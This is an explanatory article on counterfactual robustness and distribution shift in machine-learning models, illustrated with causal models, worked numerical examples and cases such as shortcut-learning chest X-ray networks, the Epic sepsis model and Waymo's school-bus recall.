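# Counterfactual robustness of learned models as a safety property in high-stakes deployment

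## What does counterfactual robustness mean?

In machine learning, a computer fits a predictive rule, called a learned model, to examples instead of following a rule that a programmer wrote. A model fitted to X-rays paired with later biopsy results, for instance, might be used to estimate the result for patients who have had no biopsy. Such a model is counterfactually robust if its inferences stay correct when part of the process that produces its data changes, for example if a clinic buys a new scanner or a health ministry widens a screening programme.

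Learning theory usually assumes that past and future cases come from the same distribution, a fixed set of probabilities for every combination of inputs and outcomes. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the rule with the lowest average error on the pooled training data. If the assumption holds, ERM provably works given enough data. In practice, the training distribution often differs from the deployment distribution, which supplies the cases the model is used on. This difference is called a distribution shift. Cases from the training distribution are in-distribution, and cases from any other are out-of-distribution (OOD). An environment is a setting with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a region or a year.

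*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis model that predicts well at the hospital where it was developed and badly at a second one. Investigators notice that the inputs have a different distribution at the second hospital, so they reweight the data to compensate. This hardly helps, because the second hospital uses different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient. They should have calibrated the measurements instead.

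Besides equipment, the patients can differ between training and deployment. People in hospital are usually sicker than people who visit a general practitioner, so a model trained on hospital patients can misjudge risk in general practice. Recording habits can differ too, as when developers train on body mass index measured in a clinic and users later enter their own estimates. The definition of a label can also change. When the criteria for sepsis changed from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3, the emphasis moved from inflammation to organ dysfunction, and a different group of patients counted as having the condition. Butler and colleagues also cite the "Will Rogers" phenomenon in oncology, in which a more sensitive test moves patients from one cancer stage to another although nobody's health has changed.

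### Types of shift

X denotes the model's inputs and Y the outcome it predicts. P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y) how often each outcome occurs. P(Y|X) is the chance of an outcome given the input, and P(X|Y) is the chance of an input given the outcome. Butler and colleagues describe one pure type of shift for each of these four quantities.

| Type | What changes | What stays fixed | Medical example |
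|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | A model trained on younger patients meets older ones |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | A disease is more common at one hospital, with the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | P(Y\|X) | P(X) | A new treatment protocol changes what happens to similar patients |
| Anti-causal feature shift | P(X\|Y) | P(Y) | Another scanner renders the same pathology differently |

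Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation the model has to learn stays the same. The model may still have to extrapolate, because its training data may contain few cases of the new kind. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

Label shift can be very large. According to *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 cases in the test set from Duke University were malignant, against 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third dataset, iCAD. Suppose a clinical sign appears in 80% of people with a disease and 20% of people without it. Where half the patients are ill, a patient with the sign has an 80% chance of being ill. Where only a fifth are ill, 1,000 patients include 160 ill people with the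 sign and 160 healthy people with it, so the chance is 50%. A model that learned the 80% figure would overestimate the chance by 30 percentage points in the second group, even though the sign is as common among ill people, and among healthy people, as it was in the first.

*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* points out that this is fairly easy to repair if the new prevalence is known, at least in simple linear models. But the paper adds that the underlying difference between sites is the prevalence of a disease's causes. If two causes of one disease produce different symptoms, P(X|Y) will change along with P(Y), and correcting for prevalence alone won't be enough.

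*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) treats concept shift as the worst case because the learned mapping from inputs to outcomes is itself out of date. For the other types, reweighting the data or aligning its features can often partly help. That ranking may understate the difficulty of changes in P(X|Y). *Causality matters in medical imaging* distinguishes a change of scanner or imaging protocol, for which standard pipelines exist, from a change in how the disease shows in the anatomy, which nobody can correct without strong assumptions about the form of the change. The same paper gives a mundane example of concept shift, in which two health centres grade identical images on slightly different scales and somebody may have to relabel the data.

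Real shifts seldom come pure. Butler and colleagues think that mixtures are the norm in healthcare.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The labels in the table describe what has changed in the data, but not why. P(Y|X) can change because the mechanism behind the outcome has changed, because a hidden common cause has become more frequent, or because the hospital now selects its patients differently. These causes can look alike in the data but need different fixes. To distinguish them, researchers draw a causal graph, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from A to B if forcing A to a different value, with everything else held fixed, would change the probability distribution of B.

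In a causal graph of lung cancer, arrows run from smoking to cancer and from cancer to weight loss. Age affects both smoking and cancer, so it is a confounder, meaning a common cause that makes two variables associated even when neither affects the other. If the health service widens its screening criteria, doctors find some tumours earlier, in patients who have not yet lost weight. Butler and colleagues draw this as a single arrow from the screening policy to weight loss. The graph then shows that the relation between cancer and weight loss will change, while the relation between smoking and cancer will stay the same.

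A structural causal model turns the drawing into equations. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a model in which every variable inside it gets its value from a function, v ← f(pa, u), where pa stands for the variable's direct causes ("parents") and u for background factors from outside the model. The model also includes a probability distribution over the background factors. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged.

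*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) uses heart failure to illustrate three kinds of question one can ask with such a model. The first is observational, P(y|x): how likely is heart failure in a patient with these measurements? The second is interventional, P(y|do(x)): how would that probability change if doctors persuaded the patient to exercise regularly? The third is counterfactual: would this patient have suffered heart failure if they had started exercising a year earlier? A counterfactual question concerns one particular case, with one factor changed and all else the same. According to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), interventional questions are typically about the future, while counterfactual ones are about something that has already happened.

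A toy model shows how the last two differ. Suppose blood pressure equals 100, plus half a person's age, plus a personal remainder that averages zero. If everyone's age were set to 40, the average pressure would be 120. For a 60-year-old woman whose pressure is 140, the formula without the remainder gives 130, so her remainder is 10. If she were 40 with the same remainder, her pressure would be 130. The general procedure is to work out the background factors from what happened, make the change, and recompute everything the change affects.

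Observational data rarely settle questions about interventions or counterfactuals. The number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate fairly well, but bringing in more storks would not raise the birth rate. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all structural causal models, data at one level (observation, intervention or counterfactual) leave questions at the higher levels open. Even experiments can therefore leave counterfactual questions unanswered. Suppose half the patients in a trial recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and harm the other half. Both explanations fit the results, but a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it under the first explanation and not under the second.

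Interventions can also describe distribution shift, and they need not be deliberate. Schölkopf and colleagues include drift in people's tastes and a mismatch between a controlled training set and the conditions of use. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, Goyal et al., 2022) illustrates the consequence with a variable that has one cause and one effect. A model can predict the variable from either. If something outside the system sets the effect, it no longer depends on the variable, so a predictor that relied on the effect goes wrong, while one that used only the cause is unaffected.

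### Staying correct under a stated set of changes

A model is counterfactually robust with respect to a set of changes to the data-generating process if its inferences remain correct under every change in the set. Its output should therefore stay the same when a factor irrelevant to the answer changes, and change accordingly when a relevant factor does.

The classification of moles and other skin lesions shows the difference. Clinicians sometimes mark a suspicious area of skin before they photograph it, so markings correlate with malignancy in the training images, and a model can use them to predict it. This correlation is spurious, meaning that it helps prediction in the training data but can change or vanish without any change in how the outcome arises, for example when the model moves to a clinic with other marking habits. The diagnosis should stay the same if an editor removes the marking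 from an image, but it should change if the lesion itself looked benign.

The first half of this property has a formal counterpart, counterfactual invariance, which requires a model to give the same output for a case and for counterfactual versions of it that differ only in a factor that should not matter. Counterfactual robustness requires more than invariance, because a program that answers "benign" for every patient is also invariant.

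For images, a generative model can supply the altered versions. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) uses one that follows the three steps above. Starting from the chest X-ray of a 52-year-old man with disease, it generates the same X-ray under do(age = 22), under do(healthy) and under do(female). A disease detector should change its answer for the healthy version, but it is less clear what it should do with the younger one. Age can be a nuisance factor that only changes how the chest looks, or a real risk factor, depending on the disease and on whether the model should report what the image shows or how likely the patient is to be ill. Someone has to decide which factors are relevant before testing begins, because the data can't settle that question.

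### Robust in what, to what, and by how much?

The word "robust" on its own is close to empty. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that it describes a relation with several places to fill. There is a target, the thing that should stay stable, most often the model's performance in use. There is a modifier, the thing that changes, such as the deployment distribution. The modifier has a domain, the range of changes under consideration, and the target has a tolerance, the amount of movement one is prepared to accept. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M over a domain D with tolerance α if

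d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for every m in D,

where d measures the distance between the target before and after the change.

"For every m" makes this a worst-case standard. A single bad scenario inside the domain breaks robustness, however unlikely it is, so nobody has to assign probabilities to scenarios. This is useful for questions such as which hospital will use a model, where Freiesleben and Grote think such probabilities are often unavailable or meaningless. Whether a model counts as robust also depends heavily on which scenarios the domain includes. Freiesleben and Grote reject a universal domain as pointless, since every model does badly on some distributions. The tolerance depends on the stakes, so a tool that supports clinical decisions should have a much smaller one than a tool that spots emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

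The scheme cannot yet serve as a safety property because its formula, read strictly, requires only stable performance. A model that is wrong half the time everywhere would count as perfectly robust. Freiesleben and Grote recognize this and say the analysis is meaningful only once a model performs well enough under its training conditions. For a safety case, it is simpler to require a minimum accuracy alongside the tolerated loss.

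### The scanner marker

A small example puts numbers on all this. A disease is present in half the patients. A clinical sign agrees with the true state (present in the ill, absent in the healthy) 80% of the time, in every hospital. The images also carry a marker that one of the scanners leaves in the corner. In the training hospital, staff send most ill patients to that scanner, and the marker agrees with the disease 90% of the time. In a new hospital the routine is the opposite and the marker agrees only 10% of the time. Among patients with the same true state, sign and marker are independent of each other. For every 1,000 patients this gives:

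| | Training hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and marker both right | 720 | 80 |
| Marker right, sign wrong | 180 | 20 |
| Marker wrong, sign right | 80 | 720 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 180 |

In the training hospital, the most accurate rule is to follow the marker every time and ignore the sign, which gives an accuracy of 90%. The choice between them matters only for the 260 patients in whom they disagree, and the marker is right in 180 of those. ERM with plenty of data will find this rule, and evaluating it on the training hospital's own test set will reveal no problem.

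The same rule is 10% accurate in the new hospital (100 of 1,000 patients), down from 90%, while a rule that uses the sign alone is 80% accurate in both hospitals. The model's confidence scores would not reveal this drop. In the training hospital, a patient with both the sign and the marker has a 97% chance of being ill (360 out of 370). In the new hospital, the chance is 31% (40 out of 130), but the model will still assign 97%.

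The marker rule fails both halves of the definition. Erasing the marker from an ill patient's image changes the diagnosis even though the patient is just as ill, and removing the clinical sign while leaving the marker does not change it.

The example also shows that types of shift can be hard to tell apart. Here, the marker's relation to the disease changes while prevalence stays at one half, which is an anti-causal feature shift. This shift also lowers P(Y|X) from 97% to 31% for patients with both features, so an analyst who looked only at that number might suspect that the disease had changed.

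Models should not always ignore such markers. Let m be the share of patients in the new hospital for whom the marker agrees with the disease. The marker rule's accuracy there is m, and the sign's is 80%, so the marker rule is more accurate as long as m stays above 80%. If agreement falls from 90% to 85%, the spurious rule is less accurate than before but still five points better than the stable one. Dropping the marker lowers accuracy by ten points in the training hospital and helps only where m is below 80%. No amount of data from the training hospital can show how likely that is.

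In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, accuracy is the target and m is the modifier. With a tolerance of five points, the marker rule is robust over the domain from 85% to 95% but far from robust over the domain from 10% to 90%. Models are also often compared by worst-case risk, which is a model's expected error in the least favourable environment of a stated set. Over the wide domain, worst-case risk is 90% for the marker rule and 20% for the sign. Over the narrow domain, it is 15% for the marker rule, which is lower than the sign's.

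Neural networks behave this way in tests designed to elicit it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes one called Colored MNIST, in which a network must tell low handwritten digits from high ones. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a rule that ignored colour and made the best possible use of shape would score 75% in both training and testing. The experimenters coloured each image red or green so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment.

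Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce the digit task to one stable bit and one unstable bit, the same structure as the scanner example. A classifier trained in the ordinary way relies on the unstable bit, which is the stronger predictor in training, and is wrong 90% of the time once that bit's agreement with the label drops to 10%. Its squared-error loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, is then 0.985, almost twice the 0.5 of a predictor that always outputs zero, favoring neither label. Using only the stable bit gives a loss of 0.375 in every environment.

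### Other properties with similar names

Adversarial robustness is the best known of the related concepts. It concerns an attacker who makes small changes to the input to cause an error, for example by adding noise too faint for a person to see to a photograph of a mole, so that the model confidently reports a malignant tumour. Freiesleben and Grote treat it as another sub-type of robustness, with a different domain. The scanner marker involves no attacker, and the change is visible. Passing a test for one kind of robustness is weak evidence of the other, because a network that reads the right clinical sign may still be vulnerable to small pixel changes, and one that resists faint noise may still rely on a large printed marker. The two kinds of failure may still share a cause. Freiesleben and Grote report a common interpretation that adversarial attacks work because models exploit any predictive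 pattern, including patterns with no causal connection to the outcome.

The word "counterfactual" is also used in work on explaining models. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the bank's model would have approved the loan at a higher income. Such an explanation is robust if it stays valid under slight changes in the situation it explains, which *RobustX* (2025), a software library for robust counterfactual explanations, treats as a basic requirement. If the bank retrains its model after a shift in its data, the applicant may earn the extra income and still be rejected. *Probabilistic Framework for Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations Under Data Shifts* is an attempt to find explanations that stay valid after such updates. This kind of robustness concerns whether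 an explanation keeps matching a model, and even a dangerous model can have a robust explanation, such as "Without the scanner marker, the diagnosis would have been negative."

Finally, in *Counterfactual Robustness*, Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2025) use the same term for something narrower. They study causal generative models, which produce images from variables linked in a causal graph, so that a user can change an image by setting one variable. They fix an intervention, such as setting a pendulum's angle to zero, and run the model on clean images and on copies corrupted with noise, blur or fog. The model is "counterfactually γ-robust" if the two sets of outputs have a similarity of at least γ. Across three models and 16 kinds of corruption, interventions on a root cause, such as the pendulum's angle, generally gave less stable images than interventions on its effects, such as the length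 of the shadow. But the test compares the model's outputs only with each other, so a model that always put the shadow on the wrong side of the pendulum could get a perfect score.

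## How have deployed models failed when conditions changed?

Real X-rays carry marks much like the scanner marker in the example above, and neural networks have learned to use them. But a model can do worse at a new site for reasons other than such a shortcut. The mix of patients or scenes may differ, or the staff may define or record the outcome differently. Only reliance on a spurious correlation is plainly a failure to learn stable relationships, and accuracy alone is not enough to identify the cause.

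### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital, both in the United States. It was a research model for a simulated screening task, not a product in clinical use. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, was 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana University's network. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

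Much of the AUC of 0.931 came from identifying where each image was taken. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH, so simply ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have scored 0.861. A network could easily learn this rule, since one that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital even without the tokens.

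Despite the drop to 0.815, the network ranked patients in Indiana about as well as it ranked patients within either training hospital. It scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone. The shortcut had certainly inflated the internal score. To test whether it also worsened performance at other hospitals, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two.

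| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is good evidence that networks use the hospital as a cue when it predicts the disease, but the evidence that they then do worse in Indiana is weaker. All four imbalanced training sets led to lower scores in Indiana than the balanced set did. However, Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, and the 95% confidence intervals for the lowest score (0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced set's score (0.645 to 0.819) overlap.

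All three causes were probably present in the original comparison. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to be moved to the radiology department, while Indiana's patients were all outpatients. Mount Sinai's labelling software also counted a case as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites used. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effects of these causes.

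Using data from only one hospital wouldn't have removed the problem. A network classified 6,254 Mount Sinai images as coming from the emergency department or the wards without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use an image's origin as a cue for the disease. The two areas used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images by hand.

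COVID-19 detectors were a more extreme case. Many developers took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly in the training data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained detectors the same way, with positive images from scientific papers and websites and negative ones from NIH. These detectors, which were also research models, lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

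DeGrave and colleagues then tested directly for a shortcut. X-rays usually carry a small marker that shows left or right, and its style differed between the sources. They swapped the markers of one positive and one negative image. The model's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the odds far less.

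The researchers also checked whether different definitions of a positive case could explain the drop in accuracy. X-rays published in scientific papers probably show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive in someone whose lungs look normal. When the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the drop remained. Together with the marker swap, this is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in accuracy alone.

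A good result in Spain would not have shown that the detectors were recognising the disease, though. In images from both sets of hospitals, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-ray beam had passed through the body. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both places, a detector can rely on it and still pass an external test.

Later work has looked for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports telltale differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images of COVIDx, an early open dataset from computer scientists. It reports no such differences in three datasets that medical professionals had curated, though these could still contain other shortcuts, such as left-right markers. A review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically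 viable models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason for this and warns that adding more data does not necessarily help.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case from clinical use is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it to give each patient a risk score. When a University of Michigan team tested it on the university's own patients in 2021, it had an AUC of 0.63, and its alerts caught 33% of sepsis cases and were right 12% of the time (restated in Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

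The disagreement with Epic was at least partly about what counts as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the company had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. Dutta and colleagues note that another group, which identified cases by diagnosis codes, found an AUC of 0.83. That group also studied different patients, so the definition of sepsis may not fully explain the difference in results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the original model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests.

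Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the sepsis model had an AUC of 0.62 on all predictions made before sepsis set in, but 0.47 on those made before treatment began. The model used antibiotics as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. The score may therefore have partly reflected doctors' suspicions, much as a well-known pneumonia model learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death because hospitals treated asthmatic patients intensively. This explanation is an inference, though. Patients also show fewer signs of sepsis early on, so earlier predictions would be harder for any model.

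Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Because all four systems had fine-tuned the new version, the study cannot show how well it would work at a new hospital without fine-tuning on local data. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

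Even after fine-tuning, catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold. Michigan's evaluation also excluded 30% of its sepsis cases because those patients met the criteria within their first hour and had no blood count yet, and Epic advises against using the score in that situation. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model does better with infections caught outside hospital than with those caught in hospital, which are more complex. If so, differences in patient mix would largely explain the variation between sites, but the study did not test this separately.

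### How much can patient mix and definitions explain?

Dutta and colleagues come closest to separating the causes by varying one thing at a time. They trained the second version of Epic's sepsis model on about 250,000 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals, then ran it during 198,494 later visits with its scores hidden from clinicians. They scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition American hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which is common in research, and 0.85 under the definition public health authorities use for surveillance. The model did not do best on Sepsis-3, even though it was trained on that definition.

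Patient mix made an even larger difference. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.92 for people who went home from the emergency department and 0.75 for those admitted to hospital. Most emergency department visitors are clearly not septic, so they are easy to rank below the few who are, but admitted patients are more uniformly ill.

For comparison, the X-ray model's AUC fell by 0.116 between its training hospitals and Indiana. A new definition alone changed the sepsis model's AUC by up to 0.09, and a different group of patients changed it by 0.17, although the model was the same. A reader who saw only the scores for emergency and admitted patients, labelled "hospital A" and "hospital B", might well suspect a shortcut. The lower score is still a problem for a ward that relies on the model for admitted patients, because the AUC there is 0.75 whatever the reason.

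The same ambiguity affects benchmarks for studying spurious correlations. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared an ordinarily trained network with one whose training discouraged use of the correlation, each on the subgroup with the worst results. The second network fitted these cases better on Waterbirds, where birds tend to appear against a matching background. It fitted them worse on NICO++, which suggests that something other than a spurious correlation makes that benchmark hard.

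### Other recent tests at new hospitals

The locally trained sepsis model was a partial success. Its AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89, slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had reported from the hospitals where it developed the model. Dutta and colleagues saw no decline over nearly six months, but the model still raised many false alarms.

A clearer success is a model that estimates the risk of delirium from clinical notes and other records. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *JAMA Network Open* study in which Mount Sinai ran the model live at a second hospital without retraining it. The AUC was 0.91 there, compared with 0.94 at the hospital that developed it, although the new patients were older and had different diagnoses. Only about a quarter of the patients it flagged had delirium. Both hospitals belong to the same health system, so their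 recording habits may have differed less than those of unrelated hospitals.

Models that predict which patients will become too cold during surgery have lost more. Yesil (2026), in *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation*, reports on a review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that pooled 28 studies of such models. The pooled C-index, which equals the AUC for a yes-or-no outcome, was 0.84 in internal validation and 0.76 in external validation. Yesil blames overfitting, but the models also scored 0.84 on their training data, and ordinary overfitting would have made their internal validation score lower than that. A difference between hospitals seems more likely, though the figures don't show what kind.

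Calibration can worsen more than ranking. In *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care*, Yesil (2026) reports that the AUC of a model for predicting risk in pregnancy fell from 0.964 in internal tests to 0.865 on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria. Its calibration error, the average distance between the predicted risk and the observed frequency, rose from 0.045 to 0.234. Among the third of women with the highest blood glucose, the AUC was only 0.581. Versions trained on different public datasets had AUCs from 0.816 to 0.920 in Nigeria, so the choice of training data accounted for much of the loss.

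### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers must usually stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after media reports that a driverless Waymo car had gone around one (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo explained the cause two months later in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

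In this case the software changed while the buses and the traffic law stayed the same. Waymo's cars already had a feature that made them move on if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. The feature worked acceptably until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed the component that supplied its inputs, which predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on while the lights were still flashing. The recall report does not specify how much of the feature or the prediction component was learned from data.

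The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, but it did not report how many school buses its cars had encountered, so nobody outside the company can calculate an error rate before or after the change.

Waymo had finished updating the vehicles by 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents that NHTSA identified took place after that date, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In November 2026 the agency began to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is looking into similar events in Austin and had not determined a probable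 cause when it described the case. Waymo's explanation may be correct about the August release but incomplete.

Unusual road conditions have also caused problems. NHTSA recorded two Waymo recalls, one because the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road, and the other because cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways. As an interim measure in both cases, Waymo restricted where or in what weather the cars drive. These restrictions narrow the range of conditions the cars face but don't make the model more robust across the original range.

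### Which failures become public

These cases can't establish how often models fail, because failures come to light selectively. One example is NHTSA's investigation into whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, which Tesla calls Full Self-Driving, detects when glare, fog or similar conditions impair its cameras and warns the driver in time. NHTSA counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, from mandatory crash reports and the media. But limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting, according to an NHTSA passage quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. When the agency requested more data in July 2026, its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) still referred to a "potential failure".

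In medicine, a model can fail without anyone noticing. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, and a hospital that doesn't test a tool can't report a drop in its performance. This leads to underreporting of failures. There is also a bias toward publishing failures, because a striking collapse makes a more interesting paper than a model that works about as well as before, and the two biases don't necessarily cancel out.

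In the medical studies, Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues also measured the sepsis model's predictions rather than harm to patients. Neither group set out to measure whether the model changed how many patients died.

The cases also do not show that a different way of training would have prevented the losses, because none of these studies compared ordinary training with a method designed to keep the model from relying on the hospital, the marker or the doctors' orders. DeGrave and colleagues did try simpler networks, in case large ones were especially prone to shortcuts, but the performance gap between old and new hospitals did not shrink.

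## Why is average accuracy not enough for safety?

The X-ray networks described above scored well on new images from their own hospitals, and those scores were correct as far as they went. They measured the average case under the conditions of training. A safety case, which is a written argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, has to cover more than the average case, for these reasons:

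1. Conditions in use will differ from those in training, and developers know only some of the differences in advance.
2. Harm is often concentrated in rare conditions, which hardly affect an average.
3. Models often fail in those conditions with high confidence, so their users get no warning.
4. Training data cannot choose between models that do equally well on the test set but differ after a shift.

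If all this is true, a safety case needs evidence of how the model behaves under specific changes named in advance. The failures in hospitals and on roads already show that conditions change in ways developers miss. Zech and colleagues, for example, only discovered that one department's images were inverted by looking through them. The rest of the argument needs more support.

### What an average leaves out

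Let c stand for a condition, such as a type of patient or a kind of weather, and H(c) for the harm that an error does there. The expected harm per case is

Σ P(c) × P(error | c) × H(c), summed over all conditions.

The average error rate is the same sum with every H(c) set to 1 and P(c) taken from the test set, so it is a poor measure of safety if some errors do much more harm than others or if the mix of conditions changes.

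In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo describes a model that was supposed to recognise collapsed lungs. Many of the training images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after they have made the diagnosis, and the model used the tube as a cue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital compares a model that looks only for the tube with one that examines the lung and is right 95% of the time in every group:

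| Group | Patients | Tube model right | Lung model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 900 | 900 | 855 |
| Collapsed lung, tube in place | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Collapsed lung, no tube yet | 20 | 0 | 19 |
| All | 1,000 | 980 (98%) | 950 (95%) |

The tube model has higher average accuracy, but it misses every undiagnosed patient, and these patients need it most. The lung model finds 19 of them and raises 45 false alarms, so the hospital may want something better than either. Even so, average accuracy ranks the two models in the wrong order, and a larger test set of the same kind would give the same ranking.

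A test set may contain too few cases of a very rare condition to measure how often the model fails on it. If a condition occurs once in 1,000 cases, a test set of 10,000 will include about ten examples. A model that fails in a quarter of such cases has about a 6% chance of getting all ten right.

Confidence scores can make up for this only if confidence falls where errors become more common. The model could then handle the high-confidence cases and leave the rest to people. In the scanner example, confidence stayed just as high at the new hospital, so sending low-confidence cases to a doctor would not have caught the errors.

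### Models that tie on the test set

In the scanner example, the wrong rule also beat the right one on the training hospital's data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) focuses more on rules that perform equally well. Suppose the clinical sign and the scanner marker had always agreed in the training hospital. A model that follows the sign and one that follows the marker would then give the same answer for every patient, and testing more patients of the same kind would not distinguish them. Which model training produced would depend on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers it starts from.

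D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same error on held-out data from the training distribution. Such ties are in one way easier to deal with than cases where the model with the wrong rule is more accurate. Giving up the scanner marker lowered accuracy in the training hospital by ten points, but when models tie, a developer can choose the one with the right rule without losing accuracy there.

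To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image-recognition network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

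A larger network, pretrained on far more images, did much better on the pixelated images (55.5%). But accuracy still varied among its copies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points on low-contrast images compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

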